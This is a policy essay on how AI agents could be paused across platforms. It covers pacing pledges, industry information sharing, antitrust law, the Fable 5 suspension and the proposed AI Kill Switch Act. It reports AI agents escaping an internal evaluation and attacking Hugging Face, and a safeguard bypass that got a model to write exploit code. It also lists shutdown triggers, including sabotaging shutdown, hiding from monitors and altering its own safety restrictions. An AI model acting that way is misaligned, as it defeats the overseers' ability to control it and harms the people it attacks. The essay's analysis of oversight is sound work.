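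In 2026, AI companies have made promises like this about how fast they develop models, but not about the traffic from agents that customers run. In February, Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes a market-leading AI company's expectation that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

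After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff were among the signers of the petition "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared a possible intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote that survival required coordination to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the industry may have to pace development to give society time to "harden".

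Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan in September:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some forms of this coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.
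3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The plan is meant to give companies time to make models safe without halting training. The order of its steps fits the model, since the first step provides the verification that the second requires. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, and that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours. Zuckerberg instead defended companies' own incentives.

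The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed at the end of September, recommended steps similar to using outside evaluators. In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. The blogger thezvi writes that the companies have not given the evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If evaluators see less than employees do, rivals have less reason to trust a company's promise to slow down.

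According to the New Indian Express article, this kind of promise is so hard to verify because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Similarly, a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because underground tests could not be detected from a distance.

Limits on agent traffic should be easier to check than halts. A rival could open an account on a marketplace, send more requests than the stated limit and see whether the marketplace refuses them. Nobody should start a cascade to test a halt, but the marketplace could run announced drills or let an auditor replay old traffic through the halt's trigger.

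The same article describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two developers. In one outcome, called Trust, both prefer to pause but each fears that the other won't. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Verification could solve Trust but not Subversion, because the laggard wants to continue. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful. Small agent platforms could be in the laggard's position, since a new marketplace with few customers and little reputation to lose has the most to gain from staying open while a larger rival is halted.

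### What AI companies share with one another

The nearest thing to an arrangement for dealing with incidents jointly is run by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers fund. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary scheme whose scope the Forum worked out with its members' experts and lawyers. Members signed the agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

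- Weaknesses in models, such as ways of getting round their safeguards
- Threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- Worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information of all three kinds, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The Forum is reporting on its own scheme, but its examples are specific. Some of this sharing would help against agent cascades. If a hidden instruction were spreading from agent to agent, one provider could send its text to the others so they could block it.

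The agreement to share warnings does not commit companies to slowing agents down together, because it covers only information and each company decides what to do with it. A brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) separates information sharing from incident response, which means containing an incident as it happens and recovering from it. The brief lists an organisation's internal teams and the affected parties as those involved in a response. It also calls for clearer frameworks and protections to give companies a reason to share information.

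Membership is narrow too. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That leaves out SpaceXAI, every Chinese developer, and companies that run agent marketplaces or payment networks without developing leading models. People who run open-weight models on their own machines aren't represented either. When activity can migrate to other platforms, a group that leaves out several large ones may gain little by throttling jointly.

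Reid and colleagues argue that other fields have already developed most of what a cross-platform halt needs. Software registries already roll back bad releases, and computer emergency response teams coordinate responses to security incidents across organisations. Reid and colleagues see the remaining obstacles as collective-action problems that need convening, standards or funding from outside any one company. For agent identity, they point to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. It became nearly universal because one organisation supplied the public good and websites only had to adopt it. A shared monitor of agent traffic could work the same way if somebody funded it.

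### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google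 DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs call these three statements a proposal, an acceptance and a confirmation. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and no court has yet accepted their argument.

The lawsuit shows a conflict between the economics and the law. A conditional promise works when companies announce what they will do if others do the same, watch one another and respond when one doesn't follow through. Cartels use the same methods to keep their members compliant, so the steps that make joint damping credible could become evidence against the companies.

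Officials mostly think companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who leads the division now, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. Others reply that uncertainty alone discourages cooperation, even if the companies would win in court. In August, Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) supported a bill to address this, and contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating the question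 in November.

Specialists also disagree about how to describe a slowdown. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks the companies should have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run.

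Joint damping of agents would be narrower than a slowdown in development, since it would last for minutes or hours and apply only during trouble. A 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department offers some guidance. It says that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats, and it contrasts this with sensitive information about prices, output, customers, costs or plans. By analogy, the legal risk probably varies a good deal with what platforms agree to do:

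| Joint measure | Likely concern | Probable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share the text of a harmful instruction that agents are spreading | Close to the cyber-threat information in the 2014 statement | Low |
| Share live transaction counts to run a common trigger | Reveals each rival's output | Moderate |
| Halt together when the trigger is met | Restricts output, but briefly and for a stated purpose | Uncertain |
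| Refuse agents from platforms that don't take part | Excludes competitors, perhaps small ones | High |
| Cap the speed of all agents permanently | Restricts output all the time | High |

Refusing to deal with outsiders would be the most effective response to migration, because a platform that stayed open during a halt would lose its connections to the others. It is also one of the riskiest responses under competition law. Mondaq advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly, keep their own decisions independent and consider whom the collaboration might exclude.

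A common rule could also limit how cautious platforms are. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic. Platforms that agree to halt at 1,000 transactions a minute should therefore leave each member free to halt at 800.

An independent body could reduce the risk from sharing transaction counts by collecting each platform's figures in confidence and publishing only the total, or an alarm when the total crossed a threshold. Each platform would then learn that the network was in trouble without seeing how much business its rivals were doing. But each would still decide for itself whether to halt, so a platform could stay open and take in the agents its rivals had turned away.

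## Who may order a pause across platforms, and who is liable for a wrong one?

If one authority could order every platform to pause, no platform could stay open and take in the agents its rivals had turned away. US stock markets have such authorities, but power over AI agents is divided between companies, which control only their own services, and governments, which have so far acted against one company at a time.

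### How the stock market settles authority

Exchanges write their own halt rules, but the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires them to file the rules with the SEC, which can reject them. Once a rule is in force, an exchange doesn't need permission for each halt, so it can stop trading in a stock within seconds and still act with public authority.

The 1934 Act gives the SEC emergency powers for events that no rule covers. The SEC can suspend trading in one stock for up to ten business days. It can suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, but it has to notify the President, who can overrule it.

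Courts also protect exchanges from lawsuits over their regulatory decisions. In 2003 Nasdaq halted trading in Corinthian Colleges, an education company, after its share price plunged within minutes, and later cancelled trades made during the plunge. An investment firm sued, claiming that Nasdaq announced the cancellations too late. In *DL Capital v. Nasdaq* (2005), the federal appeals court in New York held that Nasdaq was absolutely immune because it had been acting as a regulator.

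The immunity doesn't extend to an exchange's ordinary business. After Facebook's troubled listing in 2012, a judge allowed claims that Nasdaq had designed and tested its software badly, but dismissed claims over its decision not to halt trading. Immunity from investors' suits doesn't stop the SEC from punishing an exchange, and the SEC fined Nasdaq $10 million over the same listing.

### What providers and websites can do

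A model provider's authority over agents comes from its contract with the customer. Providers' terms commonly let them suspend an account that breaks the rules or threatens security. They can do this immediately, without anyone else agreeing on the trigger, but only on their own services.

Websites have less certain authority over the agents that visit them. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over Comet, a browser with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon argued that the agent needed its permission as well as the customer's, while Perplexity argued that the agent was entitled to do whatever the customer could do. In March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction barring Comet from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold.

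If courts ultimately accept Amazon's argument, a marketplace could pause outside agents by withdrawing its permission, and could sue a company whose agents evaded the pause. If they accept Perplexity's, the marketplace could still block agents by technical means, but it would have a weaker claim against companies that evaded the block.

Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep rival agents out, since it sells advertising to people who browse its pages. The power to pause agents is therefore also a power to exclude competitors, and Congress may limit it. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act, which would let verified agents use major online platforms on consumers' behalf. Without an exception for emergencies, a marketplace that paused all agents during a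 cascade might violate that law.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

The US government has already forced one company to withdraw a released model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only a few cybersecurity partners could use Mythos 5.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it complied with the partial suspension by cutting off everybody.

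The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau tell a company, without warning or public consultation, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to foreign nationals from every country. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

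The legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The Harvard essay notes that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that the bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't release it. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this is unpersuasive, because people can also reconstruct source code from finished software with enough work, and the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the software as releasing the code.

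Rozenshtein (2026) calls the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but says it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export. Export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, so the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to include it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

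The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other researchers could repeat the test.

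Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. DW reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks.

The suspension shows how a pause can harm the people it is supposed to protect. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, writes that the suspension came without a transition period and hurt the defenders who were using the models to find weaknesses. It is also weak evidence of how a government might stop a cascade, because Anthropic's older models stayed available and agents that lost Fable 5 could have switched to them.

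### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would write a shutdown power into law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) reached the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, though Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident.

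The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. The company must offer the system, or a product that incorporates it, to others and must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. Most agent marketplaces, wallets and gateways would fall outside it.

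The revenue test may also leave out the newest models. If each model counts as a separate technology, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in June 2026, because Fable 5 had no revenue in 2025. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and could close this gap then.

Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, and shut it down. They would also have to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or "use patterns". Suspending use patterns would be the most useful against a cascade, because a provider could refuse one kind of request, such as orders to a flooded seller, without stopping other work.

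**What triggers an order.** The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It behaves in a way that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
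- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The last two triggers have no minimum level of harm, so a coding agent that switched off a safety check its owner wanted to keep might meet the fourth. Yet a destructive cascade among obedient agents might meet none of the triggers. If 10,000 agents order the same sneakers because their owners told them to, no agent has done anything unintended. The marketplace cascade in the earlier example caused a $50 million loss, half the threshold for economic damage.

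The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and logs, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then check compliance by audit or inspection, but they couldn't pause the model themselves.

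Under the bill, an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. When writing the rules on companies' technical abilities, the Secretary must also consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or earlier version. The final rules could omit these measures, since the bill only requires the Secretary to consider them.

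A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, whereas the SEC's suspension of a stock ends after ten business days at most.

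Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A $20 million fine is about two weeks' earnings for a company that earns $500 million a year, but less than two and a half hours' earnings for one that earns $73 billion a year. The larger company might prefer to pay for a few days while it disputes the order.

The bill would probably not have helped with either of the summer's best-known incidents. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation, and Anadolu Agency notes that the bill generally covers behaviour outside such tests. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled once the agents escaped, but OpenAI traced the attack to its agents too late for any order to stop it. In the Fable 5 case, researchers had found a weakness, but no covered incident had occurred. The government could still have used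 export controls, which the bill wouldn't repeal.

The bill is also designed for one company at a time. An order goes to "the covered entity at issue", so a cascade across four providers' models might require four orders, each with its own finding that an incident had occurred. That would take officials hours at least, whereas exchanges pause trading under a rule approved in advance.

### Other US bills and the European Union

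Other proposals differ mainly in who decides and whether the harm has to happen first:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, or use of it, that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | In the House, under revision |
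| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Makes developers build in a way for people to shut systems down | Senate blocked fast passage on 16 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (House) | Shares the Senate bill's name and its aim of keeping people in control | Introduced 24 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Has the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for identifying, monitoring and revoking agents' access | Introduced 15 September |
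| EU AI Act | Lets the European Commission have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | In force, with Commission enforcement since 2 August |

The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before any damage occurred. It also covers a developer's internal use of a model, so it could apply to agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers, such as audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that one of the Act's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would keep state laws with stronger protections.

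California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state order a shutdown. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would do the least to stop agents in an emergency, but it may be the most useful for damping across platforms. If companies adopted standards for verifying who built and runs an agent, platforms could more easily count an owner's agents together.

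None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. Any that Congress hasn't passed will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, though Lieu hopes his will pass before then. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if that happened. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so it would need many Republicans.

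The European Commission can already ask developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever they are based, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company that earns $73 billion, 3% is about $2.2 billion, or roughly 110 days of the Kill Switch Act's highest fines. But evaluations and talks with the developer take time, so these powers are better suited to a dangerous model than to a cascade that lasts an afternoon.

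### The dispute over government shutdown powers

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act point to a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, says in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. This is a good argument for requiring companies to keep and test a working off switch, but it doesn't by itself show that a cabinet secretary should decide when to use it.

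Companies that use agents may be less prepared to shut them down than the developers are. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals reported that their organisation had no tested way to shut down a running agent. The survey is by Kiteworks, which sells security products and so gains from alarming results. But if the figure is roughly right, the bill would miss most of the problem, because few of these organisations would meet its revenue test.

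Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill names the official clearly enough but is much vaguer about what an order could shut off, since "proportionate" action could mean suspending one account or withdrawing a model that hospitals use. Its triggers are precise about deaths and dollar amounts but vague about unintended goals.

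Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has a more basic objection. He told Reason that officials are "far more likely" to misuse such a power than to use it to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to do only what the rules require, which would create a false sense of safety. He considers any government switch over a communications technology a threat to free speech. Proposals for an "internet kill switch" in 2010 failed partly for that reason.

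The Fable 5 order supports Thierer's fear of misuse. The government acted on disputed evidence, and Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities and that the Defense Secretary, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. But officials issued the order under an old export law with no triggers written for AI. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a process, and Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), also accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute. A new law would restrain officials only if it also stopped them from using export controls to bypass it.

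Bill Gates thinks the debate has the wrong focus. He told NBC News that agents can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and he would make monitoring mandatory instead. The Hugging Face attack fits his view, since OpenAI didn't learn soon enough that its agents were attacking anyone.

### Who pays when a pause breaks contracts

A company can have the right to pause an agent and still owe money to the people the pause harms. Suppose a travel company's agents run on one provider's model, and a two-day pause costs the company $40,000. Providers' terms commonly limit damages to what the customer paid over a recent period, often a year. Under a one-year limit, a travel company that pays $1,000 a month could recover at most $12,000, and perhaps nothing if the terms allowed the pause. The travel company may also owe refunds to its own customers, who never agreed to the provider's terms.

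A provider that pauses because of a government order has a stronger defence. US contract law generally excuses a company that can't perform because it has to obey such an order. For sales of goods, the usual rule protects a seller who complied in good faith even if the order later proves invalid. In the Fable 5 case, however, Commerce restricted only foreign nationals, so an American customer could argue that no order required Anthropic to cut her off. Anthropic could reply that it had no other way to comply in time.

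The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause that compensates customers for a wrong pause or protects a company that obeys the order from lawsuits. Suing the government would be hard, since federal law bars most damages claims over officials' policy decisions.

Liability also affects how readily a company will pause. In the earlier marketplace example, a false halt cost $2 million, of which only $400,000 was the marketplace's own lost profit, and halting a real cascade averted $50 million. Suppose that $2 million of that $50 million would have fallen on the marketplace itself. It halts when the probability of a real cascade exceeds C / (C + L), but C and L are now the costs that it has to bear:

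| What the marketplace must pay others for | Its cost of a false halt (C) | Its loss from a missed halt (L) | It halts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.4 million | $2 million | 17% |
| False halts only | $2 million | $2 million | 50% |
| Missed halts only | $0.4 million | $50 million | 0.8% |
| Both | $2 million | $50 million | 3.8% |

Only the last row gives the threshold that is best for everyone combined. A marketplace liable only for false halts waits too long, and one liable only for missed halts stops its customers' work at nearly every alarm. Exchanges are close to the first row because investors can't sue them for either error, but the SEC supervises their rules and can fine them.

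Giving platforms the same immunity without the supervision would be risky, since a marketplace could halt a rival's shopping agents on the pretext of damping. A law could instead protect a platform only if it had published its trigger, applied it to its own agents, told users immediately and reopened on schedule. This protection would also address the uncertainty that Reid and colleagues describe about operators who trigger a wider halt.

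### When nobody pauses

Victims of a cascade would have trouble proving that a company should have stopped it. If most alarms are false, as with the hourly monitor described earlier, a company that ignored one would usually have been right, though after a disaster the victims would point to the one alarm that was real.

Causation is also hard to prove. Suppose agents on three providers' models flood a seller with orders, and pauses by any two providers would have stopped the flood. If none paused, each can argue that pausing alone would have made no difference. Courts have ways to handle such cases, but the outcomes are unpredictable. A clear duty to pause on a shared signal would help the seller, because each provider that ignored the signal would have breached its own duty.

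Two bills would make some of these lawsuits easier. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the operators and developers of agents over hacking. They would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not a flood of legitimate orders.

### When agents cross borders

A pause ordered in one country can stop work in another, where the people affected have no say. If the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered an American provider to shut a model down, a German hospital's booking agents that run on it would stop too. Under the bill, only the provider could challenge the order, so the hospital would have to rely on a foreign company to go to court. Its contract with the provider might not help, because the provider was obeying the law.

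A regional order has the opposite problem. If the Commission had a model withdrawn from the EU, it could keep running in the United States, and American customers' agents could still flood a European seller with orders. The seller could block the agents or sue their owners, but to sue it would have to find the owners first. Thierer makes a similar point about Chinese systems, which American law doesn't govern.
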